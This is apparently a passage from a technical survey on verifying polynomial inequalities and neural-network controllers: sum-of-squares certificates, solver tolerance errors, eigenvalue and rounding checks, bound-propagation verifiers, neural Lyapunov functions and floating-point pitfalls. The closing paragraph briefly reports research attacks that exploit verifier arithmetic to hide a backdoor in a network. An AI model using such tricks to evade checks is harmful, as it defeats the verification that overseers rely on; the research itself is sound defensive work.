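Similar certificates can show that a set of inequalities has no solution, which is what an SMT solver has to establish when it answers "unsatisfiable". Monniaux and Corbineau, in *On the Generation of Positivstellensatz Witnesses in Degenerate Cases*, give the example y² − 2 ≥ 0 and 1 − y⁴ ≥ 0. The certificate is

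(2/3 + y²/3)(y² − 2) + (1/3)(1 − y⁴) + 1 = 0

If both inequalities held, the left side would be at least 1. A theorem called the Positivstellensatz guarantees that every unsatisfiable system of polynomial inequalities has a certificate of this general kind. However, no practical bound on its degree is known, and the number of products it may need grows exponentially with the number of inequalities. Users therefore search only for certificates of a fixed low degree. This makes the method incomplete but still sound, because a correct certificate of any degree is a proof. A failed search is inconclusive because the dynamical system may be unsafe, the certificate may have a higher degree, or the system may be safe but have no polynomial barrier certificate.

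### How a solver certifies something false

Suppose we ask for the largest number γ such that x⁴ − 2x² + 2 − γ is a sum of squares. The correct answer is 1, since the polynomial equals (x² − 1)² + 1. SDP solvers work in floating point and stop when the equations hold to within some tolerance, say 10⁻⁸. So a solver might return 1.000000001, which amounts to the claim that

x⁴ − 2x² + 1 − 10⁻⁹

is never negative. At x = 1 it equals −10⁻⁹. The solver could support its claim with the Gram matrix of (x² − 1)², which is positive semidefinite and matches every coefficient of the polynomial except the constant, where it is off by 10⁻⁹. That is well within the tolerance.

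Such errors can matter in engineering because a small error in a coefficient can cause a large error in the polynomial's value. For example, x² − 10⁻⁹x⁴ differs from the square x² by only 10⁻⁹ in one coefficient, but at x = 100,000 it equals −90 billion.

Roux, who works at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, gives a case from program verification in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations* (2022). A loop starts with x₁ and x₂ anywhere within 1.5 of the origin. Each pass sets x₁ to x₁x₂ and then sets x₂ to −x₁. Numerical optimisation produced the claim that

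1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 5×10⁻⁷(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴) ≥ 0

in every state the loop reaches. We can test this by hand. If both variables start at 1.06, the left side is about 3.4. After three passes x₁ is about −1.59 and x₂ about 1.59, and the left side is about −2.4. After six passes the variables are about 42 in size, and they keep growing. The solver gave no warning.

Roux (2025), in *Numerical Computations and Proofs from Proof-Assistants to Aerospace Applications*, reports that some published polynomial invariants pass a formal check and others are wrong. He plots an incorrect one, a polynomial of degree 6 with 28 coefficients for a program with only two variables. A reader would probably not have noticed the mistake from the printed formula.

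Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Validating numerical semidefinite programming solvers for polynomial invariants*, examined what goes wrong when researchers use SDP solvers to find invariants. They list floating-point errors, ill-conditioned problems, problems whose solutions leave no room for error, and peculiarities of the solvers' algorithms. They also found that existing tools for guaranteed semidefinite programming were often inadequate for this work. We cannot infer from these findings what fraction of solver-produced invariants is false.

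### Checking the smallest eigenvalue

The repair is a test on the solver's output, so it does not require a better solver. Let Q be the s × s matrix that the solver returned, and let δ be the *residual*, the largest difference between a coefficient of p and the corresponding coefficient of zᵀQz. The smallest *eigenvalue* of Q is the least value of zᵀQz over all lists z of numbers whose squares add up to 1. The test accepts p only if this eigenvalue is at least s·δ. Johan Löfberg, who developed YALMIP, published the test in 2009.

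The test is sound because, if the monomials in z can produce every term of p, then p equals zᵀ(Q + E)z exactly for some correction E whose entries are at most δ in absolute value. For any unit vector v, vᵀEv is at most s·δ in absolute value. So if vᵀQv is at least s·δ for every unit vector v, then Q + E is positive semidefinite and p is a sum of squares, whatever the exact value of E.

For the false claim above, s is 3 and δ is 10⁻⁹, so the matrix passes the test only if its smallest eigenvalue is at least 3×10⁻⁹. That eigenvalue is zero, so the test rejects the claim. No other matrix could pass either, because passing would prove that the polynomial is nonnegative.

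The Gram matrix in the table for x⁴ − 2x² + 2 has a smallest eigenvalue of about 0.154. A third of this is about 0.05, so the matrix would still prove the claim if its coefficients were off by 0.05. A solver tolerance of 10⁻⁸ is about five million times smaller than that.

A program can run the test in ordinary floating point. It bounds the residual with interval arithmetic, subtracts s·δ from each diagonal entry of Q, and tries to write the result as RᵀR, which is possible only if the matrix is positive semidefinite. This *Cholesky decomposition* takes about s³ operations. If the program also allows for rounding errors in the decomposition, success proves that the matrix is positive semidefinite.

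In practice the test often fails on true claims, because a solver that maximises an objective usually returns a point at the boundary of the feasible set. To avoid this, Roux and colleagues add *padding*. They ask the solver for a matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is at least s·δ, estimating δ from the solver's stopping tolerance. In the example with γ, a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ means lowering γ by about 10⁻⁷, so the claim γ = 0.9999999 passes the test but γ = 1 never does.

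Martin-Dorel and Roux (2017), in *A reflexive tactic for polynomial positivity using numerical solvers and floating-point computations*, moved the check into the proof assistant Coq, now named Rocq. The solver returns a matrix, and a procedure with a machine-checked proof of correctness checks it, so a faulty solver can only make the proof fail. Their library took 0.46 seconds to prove that a three-variable polynomial with more than 80 terms is nonnegative.

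### Rounding to exact fractions

An alternative is to turn the approximate matrix into an exact one. In *Computing sum of squares decompositions with rational coefficients*, Peyrl and Parrilo (2008) round the entries to fractions, adjust them so that the equations hold exactly, and check in exact arithmetic that the matrix is still positive semidefinite.

Roux (2018), in *Sum-of-square optimization for verification*, uses the polynomial 2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴ as an example. With the monomials x², y² and xy, matching coefficients leaves a single free number λ, and the rows of the Gram matrix are (2, −λ, 1), (−λ, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 2λ − 1). The matrix is positive semidefinite for any λ between about 0.77 and 3. If a solver returned 1.9999987, we could round it to 2, and the equations would hold exactly, since all the other entries follow from λ. Gaussian elimination in fractions then produces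 the pivots 2, 3 and 13/6. All are positive, which proves that the matrix is positive semidefinite. Roux chooses λ = 3, which gives a shorter decomposition:

½(2x² − 3y² + xy)² + ½(y² + 3xy)²

But its smallest eigenvalue is zero, so the eigenvalue test would reject that matrix, while it would accept λ = 2.

Researchers sometimes round by eye. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesizing Basic Semialgebraic Invariants by Semidefinite Programming*, obtained the candidate x² − 1.9999999999993848y² − 3.959980272907701 ≤ 0 for a small program. They acknowledged that numerical errors can make such a result false, guessed that the intended invariant was x² − 2y² − 3.95998 ≤ 0, and confirmed it exactly with Z3.

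A theorem prover can check a polynomial identity with exact fractions by expanding both sides. John Harrison's procedure for HOL Light calls an SDP solver, rounds the result and has HOL Light prove the identity, so the solver stays outside the trusted base. KeYmaera X likewise checks the invariants that its untrusted generator, Pegasus, generates. *Sums of squares in Macaulay2* (Cifuentes, Kahle and Parrilo, 2020) provides the rounding method in a computer algebra system. *Exact safety verification of hybrid systems using sums-of-squares representation* applies the same approach to invariants of hybrid systems, but first refines the numerical solution so that the nearby fractions are easier to identify.

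Roux tested both repairs inside an SMT solver named Alt-Ergo, on 168 numerical problems that include control programs of the kind found in aircraft. These are the numbers of problems that each solver proved unsatisfiable:

| Solver | Proved (of 168) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Alt-Ergo with SOS and the eigenvalue test | 163 | 91 s |
| Z3 | 47 | 941 s |
| SMT-RAT | 39 | 79 s |
| Alt-Ergo with SOS and rounding to fractions | 36 | 1.5 s |
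| Alt-Ergo alone | 27 | 0.1 s |
| CVC4 | 25 | 698 s |
| Yices 2 | 22 | 0.2 s |

The result depends heavily on the choice of problems. On 6,549 standard benchmarks for real arithmetic, Alt-Ergo with the eigenvalue test proved 4,015, while Z3 proved 5,355 and Yices 2 proved 5,331. Roux concludes that the method does not outperform symbolic solvers in general but solves some problems that they cannot. He recommends trying the eigenvalue test first, because it takes little computation, and rounding to fractions only if the test fails and the problem is small.

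### Problems with no room to round

Both repairs work best when the polynomial's other Gram matrices near the solution are also positive semidefinite. This fails for x⁴ − 2x² + 1 = (x² − 1)². Its Gram matrix has diagonal entries 1, t and 1 and off-diagonal corner entries −(2 + t)/2, and it is positive semidefinite only for t = 0. A solver might return t = 10⁻⁹ or t = −10⁻⁹, and neither gives a positive semidefinite matrix.

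If p is zero at a point where z is not, then zᵀQz is also zero there for every Gram matrix Q, so the smallest eigenvalue of Q cannot be positive. The eigenvalue test therefore cannot prove an inequality that holds with no margin unless someone first removes the monomials that cause the problem. Rounding sometimes succeeds, for example if it happens to turn 10⁻⁹ into 0.

In *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach to the Decision of Polynomial Inequalities* (2009), Monniaux argued that such degenerate problems are the general case when one uses SDP to refute polynomial inequalities. The difficulty is real, but that verdict may have been too harsh, since Harrison had reported useful results with the approach two years earlier.

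Removing monomials often suffices. As Monniaux and Corbineau describe it, Erich Kaltofen and his colleagues solve the problem numerically, look for rows of the matrix whose entries are all tiny, and drop the corresponding monomials. For x⁴ − 2x² + 1, the row of x contains only t ≈ 10⁻⁹ and zeros. Without x, the equations have a unique solution, the exact matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

Lyapunov functions need the same treatment, because V and its rate of change are zero at the equilibrium. For dx/dt = −x and V = x², we must prove that 2x² is positive for x ≠ 0, which dReal cannot decide near the equilibrium. The matrix has a row of zeros if we use the monomials 1 and x, but if we use only x, it is the single number 2, which leaves plenty of margin. The proof then covers every state.

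Monniaux and Corbineau generalise Kaltofen's method. If a solution Q has no room around it, then Qv = 0 for some nonzero vector v, which need not correspond to a single monomial. In the example, v = (1, 0, 1), because the columns of 1 and x² add to zero. Their program uses a lattice algorithm to look for a short whole-number vector that the approximate matrix sends almost to zero. It then adds Qv = 0 as an exact equation, which shrinks the search space, and repeats until the solution has enough room in the remaining space for ordinary rounding to work.

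The guess at v can be wrong, and on search spaces with 3,000 or more dimensions the program sometimes missed solutions. The program cannot return a false certificate, because it checks the final result exactly. The method also assumes that a rational solution exists. Some semidefinite programs have only irrational solutions, and rounding to rational numbers cannot produce an exact certificate for those.

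## Neural controllers and neural certificates: both families on the same problem

A neural controller is a network that reads a system's state, usually at fixed intervals, and outputs the next action, such as a motor torque. Engineers can try to prove such a system safe by enclosing its trajectories up to a time limit, as flowpipe tools do, or by finding a Lyapunov function or barrier certificate, which may itself be a neural network. Both approaches require bounds on a network's output over a whole set of states. Sum-of-squares methods do not apply directly, because ReLU and sigmoid networks are not polynomials.

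### Keeping track of shared inputs

Take y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts each bracket in [−2, 2] and therefore y in [−4, 4]. But x₁ cancels, so y = 2x₂ and the true range is [−2, 2].

For each quantity, a zonotope tool stores a centre and one coefficient per input. The first bracket has coefficients (1, 1) and the second (1, −1). Subtracting them gives (0, 2), so the tool finds the exact range. *Linear bound propagation* gets the same result by working backwards from y = h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the brackets, and replacing each with its formula until only the inputs remain.

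Both methods are exact for sums and fixed weights, and lose precision at the ReLU units. If a unit's input h lies between −2 and 2, its output is at most h/2 + 1 and at least αh for any slope α from 0 to 1. Linear bound propagation replaces the unit with two such lines. Consider s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The upper lines add up to x₁ + 2, so s is at most 3. With α = 0, the lower lines add up to 0, so s is at least 0. Zonotopes are symmetric, so the standard zonotope method needs parallel lines, here h/2 and h/2 + 1, which give a worse lower bound.

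| Method | (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] |
| Intervals | [−4, 4] | [0, 4] |
| Zonotopes | [−2, 2] | [−1, 3] |
| Linear bound propagation | [−2, 2] | [0, 3] |

An upper bound on the formula needs the lower line for any unit the formula subtracts. For ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂), the upper bound is h₁/2 + 1 − αh₂. Its maximum is 3 with α = 1, but α = ½ lowers it to 2, the exact value. The neural network verifier α,β-CROWN, which Huan Zhang and his colleagues develop, searches for good slopes by gradient descent.

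The verifier needs the range of h before it can draw the lines for a unit. It can find this range by running the same backward procedure from that unit. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, note that one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. They also give tangent and secant lines for sine and, for a product of two variables, four linear bounds that depend on the variables' ranges. The verifier can therefore handle the equations of a physical system together with the network that controls it.

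Linear bounds can also shorten proofs that don't involve networks. A simple interval solver needed 13 halvings to show that x² − 2x + 1.001 ≤ 0 has no solution between 0 and 3. Since x² never falls below its tangent at x = 1, which is 2x − 1, the left side is at least 2x − 1 − 2x + 1.001 = 0.001 everywhere, so no splitting is needed. The choice of tangent matters, because the one at the middle of the range, x = 1.5, gives a lower bound of only −1.249.

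When the bounds are too loose, α,β-CROWN uses *branch and bound*, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. Halving the range of x₁ lowers the upper bound on s from 3 to about 2.67. Splitting on whether each unit is active works better here. In the four cases, s equals 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 0, and none of these exceeds 2. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. dReal also splits boxes, but it bounds them with interval arithmetic and does not use graphics processors.

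### Star sets, zonotopes and the people who brought them

Linear bound propagation for networks was developed in machine learning, but several competing techniques came from control research. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes three tools whose developers also work on control systems. CORA, from Matthias Althoff's group in Munich, propagates zonotopes through a network in large batches on a graphics processor. NNV, from Taylor Johnson's group at Vanderbilt University, and nnenum, from Stanley Bak's group at Stony Brook University, use *star sets*, which Bak had earlier used in Hylaa, a reachability tool for linear systems.

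A star set is like a zonotope, except that its coefficients can satisfy any linear inequalities instead of ranging freely between −1 and 1. To apply a ReLU unit exactly, the tool splits the star in two, keeping h where h ≥ 0 and setting it to 0 elsewhere. Both pieces are also stars. For s above, this produces at most four stars, one for each activity pattern, and linear programming then finds the exact range [0, 2]. The number of stars can double at every unit, so the tools also have a faster version that keeps one star and bounds the unit's output between lines.

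The cutting step resembles what a flowpipe tool does when a set meets a guard, so the transfer was fairly direct. Both fields had to push a set through linear maps and then cut it with a plane.

Tools carried over from hybrid systems verification did not dominate neural network verification. α,β-CROWN won the 2025 competition, while CORA, NNV and nnenum finished fourth to sixth of seven. Methods have since moved in the other direction too, and some control tools now use linear bound propagation.

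### Putting the network back in the loop

Bounding a neural network's output once is easier than bounding a system that runs the network repeatedly. Suppose the state x starts between −1 and 1, the controller outputs u = −x, and the next state is x + u/2. The state then halves at every step. A tool that passes only the range of u to the physical model would combine any x in [−1, 1] with any u in [−1, 1] and obtain [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state. After ten steps its range would reach about ±58, although the true state would be within 0.001 of zero.

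If the tool instead uses the bound u = −x ± 0.1, it obtains x/2 ± 0.05, and the range shrinks towards ±0.1. The error in the network's bound still keeps the range from shrinking to zero, but the analysis now captures the feedback that keeps the system stable. Closed-loop tools therefore try to preserve the relation between the state and the control action.

Verisig, which Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published in 2019, turns the network into a hybrid system. For a fixed input x, let g(t) be the sigmoid function applied to tx. Then g starts at ½, follows g' = xg(1 − g), and equals the sigmoid of x after one unit of time. If x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, for example, g ends between about 0.711 and 0.750. Each layer of the network becomes a mode that runs for one unit of artificial time while the physical state stays fixed. Flow\* can then enclose the whole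 system with Taylor models. The user needs no separate network verifier, but every unit adds a variable and every layer adds a nonlinear flowpipe computation.

CROWN-Reach, a newer tool from Zhang's group, still uses Flow\* for the physical system but computes linear bounds for the network directly. It inserts those bounds into the Taylor models symbolically, so the control action remains a function of the state. JuliaReach combines Taylor models for the physical system with zonotopes for the network. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and nonlinear dynamics. immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, builds a larger differential equation whose single trajectory describes an enclosure of all the original trajectories. It gets the network's linear bounds from CROWN, the bound propagation method at the core of α,β-CROWN.

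### The 2026 results

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report: Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems*, ran these four tools on the same server. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, had five, because NNV also took part that year. All 12 benchmarks stayed the same. These are some of the 2026 results:

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
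|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | Verified, 33 s | Verified, 3,466 s | Undecided | No result |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | Undecided | Verified, 67 s | Verified, 825 s | No result |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | Violation, 5.6 s | Violation, 1.2 s | Violation, 0.4 s | No result |
| Single pendulum | Verified, 4.1 s | Verified, 0.6 s | Verified, 4.1 s | Violation, 0.03 s |
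| Navigation, standard training | Verified, 412 s | Verified, 135 s | Not verified | No result |
| Navigation, robust training | Verified, 2.3 s | Verified, 22 s | Verified, 7.6 s | Verified, 33 s |

The quadrotor has 12 state variables, and its network has three hidden layers of 64 units. The quadrotor's position and velocity may start anywhere within 0.4 of zero in each direction. The network updates the control action every 0.1 seconds, and the quadrotor has to settle at an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 seconds. CROWN-Reach proved this by dividing the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach took about 10 seconds, but proved it only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each direction.

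The double pendulum has only four variables, but its two links affect each other strongly. With the "less robust" controller, CROWN-Reach used 225 pieces and JuliaReach used 72. JuliaReach took 825 seconds, down from roughly 40 minutes in 2025. The "more robust" controller has a tighter requirement and violates it when all four variables start at 1.3, so the names do not indicate which system is safer in the benchmark.

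CORA was about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor but could not solve the pendulum, so a single ranking would hide differences that matter to users. The hardware may also have favoured some tools. Sasaki and colleagues list a 64-core processor but no graphics processor, and bound propagation usually runs fastest on graphics processors.

immrax solved a different problem from the others. It assumes that the network adjusts its action continuously, while the benchmarks hold each action constant until the next sample. On the single pendulum, where samples are 0.05 seconds apart, this changes the answer. The sampled controller brings the angle into the required range within half a second, and the continuous one is too slow from one corner of the starting set. Both verdicts can be correct. On attitude control, the results table marks immrax's run as a violation, whereas the accompanying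 text reports that immrax verified the benchmark.

CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach agreed on every problem that all three settled. This is reassuring, but the networks were small, with fewer than 1,000 units and at most five hidden layers. The verifiers in the 2025 open-loop competition handled much larger networks.

The navigation results suggest that training can matter as much as the verifier. CORA verified the robust controller, trained on whole sets of states, about 180 times faster than the one trained on individual points, although the two have the same architecture. Researchers who look for neural certificates, such as Lyapunov functions, have also used training to make verification easier.

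### Learning a Lyapunov function with dReal

Unlike a flowpipe, a Lyapunov function V gives a guarantee without a time limit. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained a neural network to be such a function, together with the controller. (Their controllers were almost always linear functions of the state, so V was the main neural part.)

They alternate between two programs. The *learner* adjusts V and the controller on sample states, penalising any state where V is not positive or does not decrease. The *falsifier*, dReal, then searches for a state x that satisfies

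x₁² + … + xₙ² ≥ ε and (V(x) ≤ 0 or V'(x) ≥ 0)

where V' is the rate of change of V along the trajectory through x. If dReal answers "unsatisfiable", V meets the conditions everywhere in the chosen region outside a small ball around the equilibrium. If it answers "delta-satisfiable", the learner adds the state it returned to the training data and tries again.

dReal's tolerance δ does little harm in this arrangement. A false alarm only adds an unnecessary training point, though repeated false alarms could keep the loop from ending. The ball around the equilibrium prevents most of them, for the same reason that excluding a neighbourhood helped in the example dx/dt = −x. Its size deserves attention, however. For an inverted pendulum, Chang and colleagues set ε to 0.04 in the final check. The formula compares ε with the squared distance, so the ball has a radius of 0.2, or about 11 degrees if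 all of it is in the angle. Their algorithm listing calls ε a radius instead, which would make it about 2 degrees.

They tested four systems. The last check by dReal took 0.6 seconds for the pendulum, which has two state variables, about 458 for a four-variable robot with two links, and about 51 for a six-variable model of a hovering aircraft. The results table gives no units, but the context suggests seconds. Learning took much longer, up to 6,000 for the robot. For the robot and the aircraft, they slightly relaxed the conditions to avoid numerical trouble in dReal, so those two results are weaker evidence for an exact proof.

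For the pendulum, the conditions held within a distance of 6 from the equilibrium, while sum-of-squares optimisation produced an ellipse measuring 1.75 by 1.2. The pendulum was the only one of the four systems for which the sum-of-squares function passed dReal's check, which fits optimisers' record of returning slightly invalid certificates. Yet the plot by Chang and colleagues shows trajectories leaving the sum-of-squares region. That could not happen if the region were a level set of V inside the domain that dReal had checked, so the plotted region is probably not what dReal checked. Chang and colleagues report that their regions were three to six times as large as those from linear control theory.

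*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) mentions errors and reproducibility problems in this approach's results for systems with more than two variables.

### Mixed-integer programming and its missing regions

Hongkai Dai and colleagues replaced dReal with mixed-integer programming in 2021. This kind of optimisation combines linear constraints with variables that can only be 0 or 1. If a ReLU unit's input h lies between ℓ and u, with ℓ negative and u positive, four constraints describe its output z exactly:

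z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, z ≤ ub, z ≤ h − ℓ(1 − b)

When b = 1, the second and fourth constraints force z = h. When b = 0, the first and third force z = 0. A solver can therefore search for the state that violates the Lyapunov condition most, and if the greatest violation is zero, the condition holds.

This encoding exploits the structure of ReLU networks and needs no tolerance in principle, but it requires the physical system to be piecewise linear too. A pendulum's equation contains a sine, so the user has to replace it with straight segments. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) contrasts this with dReal, which accepts the sine directly. Unless someone accounts for the error in the segments, the proof covers only the approximated system.

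In 2023, Junlin Wu and colleagues extended this line of work to a cart-pole, a pendulum on a moving cart with four state variables, and to an aircraft with six. Yang and colleagues verified the same trained models with α,β-CROWN:

| System | State variables | α,β-CROWN | Mixed-integer verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 11.3 s | 7.8 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | 11.7 s | 13.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 129 s | 448 s |
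| Aircraft (PVTOL) | 6 | 217 s | 1,935 s |

Start-up time accounts for most of α,β-CROWN's 11.3 seconds on the pendulum, so its advantage appears only on the larger systems. For the aircraft in the last row, Yang and colleagues discovered that the mixed-integer implementation had skipped parts of the state space, and they made α,β-CROWN check the same incomplete regions to keep the timing fair. When Wu's team corrected the code, the verification of the aircraft failed. The published proof was wrong because it omitted cases, an error that neither outward rounding nor a better solver would have caught.

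### Bound propagation and a better question

Yang and colleagues also changed what the verifier has to prove. Earlier teams required V to decrease throughout a box, then kept only the largest level set of V that fit inside it. States outside that level set had no guarantee but could still make the proof fail.

The newer condition applies to systems that move in discrete steps. It requires that, for every state x in the box, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or the next state stays in the box and its V is at most (1 − κ)V(x). Here ρ marks the edge of the region to be certified and κ sets how fast V must shrink. The region where V < ρ may extend to the sides of the box, because the condition separately keeps trajectories inside.

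In one of their examples, the next state is 0.9x on the square where both variables lie between −1 and 1, and V = x₁² + x₂². The old method certifies only the disk of radius 1, about 79% of the square, while the new condition certifies the whole square.

They train the controller without calling a verifier. A fast gradient-based search finds states that violate the condition, and once it finds no more, α,β-CROWN checks the finished network. They construct V to be zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, which leaves fewer conditions to check. Verification took 33 seconds for a two-variable pendulum and 1.1 hours for a six-variable planar quadrotor.

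They also considered controllers that do not see the full state. A second network then estimates the state from the sensors, and the proof has to cover the estimation error as well as the state. For a pendulum with only an angle sensor, the proof had four variables and verification took 94 seconds. For a planar quadrotor with a lidar distance sensor, it had eight variables and took 8.9 hours. Sum-of-squares methods could not handle the lidar formula directly, because it divides by a cosine and has a cut-off at 5 metres. Verification time still grows steeply with dimension, and eight variables is few for a robot.

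For the pendulum and path tracking, the new regions contain every earlier region in the comparison, including those verified with dReal. Better training and the weaker condition also contributed to this result, and the comparison does not include running times, so it does not isolate the effect of replacing the solver. Li and colleagues say that α,β-CROWN handles many of dReal's problems much more scalably, but their tutorial does not time the two solvers on the same formula.

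CT-BaB, a later training method, uses the verifier's bounds. Since linear bounds depend smoothly on the network's weights almost everywhere, training can push the lower bound in each part of the state space above zero and split the parts where it remains negative. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN verified the resulting controller for a planar quadrotor five times faster than one trained on counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues describe a way to speed up the verifier itself, which discards impossible parts of the input space and cuts the running time on neural Lyapunov functions by more than half.

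Tolerances still need care. dReal's δ can only cause false alarms, but the tolerance in a short code example by Li and colleagues weakens the requirement itself. The code checks whether V(next) − V(x) + 0.1V(x) is below 10⁻⁶ throughout a box, which allows V(next) to be as large as 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶. As long as the trajectory stays in the box, V must fall towards 10⁻⁵ but not necessarily to zero, so the check proves convergence to a small region, not to the equilibrium. The result is still useful if the user understands this limit.

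### Barrier functions

Li and colleagues use the opposite sign from the earlier barrier certificates, so the safe states are those where h(x) ≥ 0. On these states, h may fall no faster than αh, where α is a fixed positive number. A trajectory that starts with h(0) > 0 then satisfies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so h never reaches zero.

The factor h fixes the weakness in the condition that applied only at the boundary. In the counterexample, x' = 1 and B = x³, so h = −x³. At x = −0.1, h is 0.001 and falls at a rate of 0.03, so α must be at least 30. At x = −0.01, α must be at least 300. No fixed α works all the way to the boundary, so this function correctly fails the new condition.

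If h is a neural network, the verifier also has to bound its derivatives. α,β-CROWN does this by adding the derivative computation to the network and bounding the enlarged formula. When the engineer has not yet chosen a controller, the condition requires only that some allowed action keep h from falling too fast. If the action enters the equations linearly and the allowed actions form a polytope, such as a box, a best action is always at a corner, so the verifier only has to check the maximum over finitely many corners.

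### What dReal still does

dReal remains relevant despite these advances. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) lists it among the representative solvers for certifying stability, and notes that researchers have extended the learner–falsifier loop to systems with unknown equations. For these systems, the formula that the solver checks includes a bound on the learned model's error.

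dReal can treat the solution of a differential equation as a constraint, while α,β-CROWN evaluates a finite sequence of elementary operations over a box. With α,β-CROWN, a user can certify a condition on derivatives at every state, but a question about where a continuous trajectory is after two seconds first needs a formula or an enclosure for that trajectory. dReal users also have Kong and colleagues' procedure for finding Lyapunov coefficients and proving them correct in a single query. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) points to dReal's support for exponentials, which is enough to express sigmoid networks exactly.

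α,β-CROWN now has an interface that accepts scripts written for dReal after a change to one import line. This makes it easy to try both on the same problem. The resemblance is partly superficial, because α,β-CROWN can return "unknown", an answer that delta-completeness rules out in theory.

### VerSAILLE: a proof that writes the query

The methods so far use a numerical tool to analyze the physical system and the network together. VerSAILLE, introduced in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024), instead uses a theorem prover for the physical system, so a neural verifier only has to check a property of the network.

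The KeYmaera X proof for VeriPhy's robot covers any controller that always chooses a speed v of 0, or one of at most V when the distance d to the obstacle is at least εV, where ε is the longest time between controller runs. VeriPhy uses a ModelPlex formula to test each choice while the robot runs. VerSAILLE uses the same kind of formula to check, before deployment, whether the network could ever violate it.

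Let V be 2 metres per second and ε half a second, so the robot needs at least 1 metre to move. Suppose the network computes

v = ReLU(d − 1) − ReLU(d − 3)

The neural verifier checks whether any d ≥ 0 gives v < 0, v > 2, or v > 0 with d < 1. The condition d ≥ 0 comes from the loop invariant in the proof, so the user need not guess which states matter. No violation exists, because v is 0 up to 1 metre, rises to 2 at 3 metres, and stays there. Together with the KeYmaera X proof, this shows that the robot is safe for unlimited time. The neural verifier never has to follow a trajectory, so there is no enclosure that could grow from one step to the next.

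If training had produced ReLU(d − 0.9) − ReLU(d − 2.9), the verifier would return a violation, for example at d = 0.95, where the speed is 0.05. The robot would be in no danger, because it would move only 2.5 centimetres before the controller ran again. The rule in the proof is stricter than necessary, as are the conditions for ACAS X. The engineer could retrain the network or prove that a looser rule is safe, such as v ≤ d/ε, which this network satisfies.

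Safety conditions for real systems often contain products and squares. Braking distance, for example, grows with the square of speed. Most neural verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues built a second tool, Mosaic, which breaks a polynomial condition into linear queries for an existing verifier and handles the remaining nonlinear parts itself. Mosaic is sound and complete for networks with piecewise linear units.

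They applied the combination to networks that give pilots vertical collision-avoidance advice. They proved safety for unlimited time in two scenarios and mapped the regions of counterexamples in others. The 2026 competition includes similar networks, but its benchmark covers only ten one-second steps. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach also considered only one of the accelerations the pilot might choose at each step, either the middle value or the one judged worst, so their "verified" results do not guarantee safety for the others.

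VerSAILLE requires a proof about the physical system, including its invariant. Producing this proof takes expertise, but a team can reuse it for every network it trains for the same system. The guarantee depends on the neural verifier as well as the small KeYmaera X kernel, because the safety argument takes the verifier's "no violation" result as a premise and KeYmaera X does not check it.

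## Floating-point error in neural network verifiers

When a flowpipe tool analyses a differential equation, only the tool introduces rounding error, because the equation is defined over the real numbers. A deployed neural network also introduces rounding error, since it typically computes in 32-bit floating point, which keeps about seven decimal digits. Most verifiers prove properties of an ideal version of the network that computes with real numbers, so a property can be correctly proved and still fail for the deployed network.

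### One network, several programs

The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the terms. In 64-bit arithmetic, the numbers just above 2⁵³ are 2 apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. Adding 1 to 2⁵³ twice therefore gives 2⁵³, while adding the two ones together first gives 2⁵³ + 2. A unit in a network may add up hundreds of terms, and their order can depend on the software library, the processor and the number of inputs the program handles at once. ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging networks, does not specify an order, so the same file can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

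Rounding can also break properties that hold in exact arithmetic. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows, but Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that its 32-bit version sometimes does. At x = 15 it gives 0.9375, and at x ≈ 15.0000029 it gives about 0.9374999, because the sum 1 + |x| rounds up. They checked 57 such properties of common activation functions by trying every 32-bit input, and 13 failed.

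An error in the seventh digit normally changes a verifier's verdict only if the requirement holds by a similarly small margin, but someone can design the network so that the error grows.

### Two early attacks

Two research groups published attacks of this kind in 2021. Jia and Rinard took inputs that a verifier had certified as robust, meaning that no small change would alter the label, and found nearby inputs that the network, running in floating point, labeled differently. Zombori and colleagues attacked the verifier's own arithmetic by building a network that causes numerical errors in the mixed-integer solver, which some verifiers call to settle cases that faster bounding methods leave open. They used these errors to hide a backdoor from the verifier.

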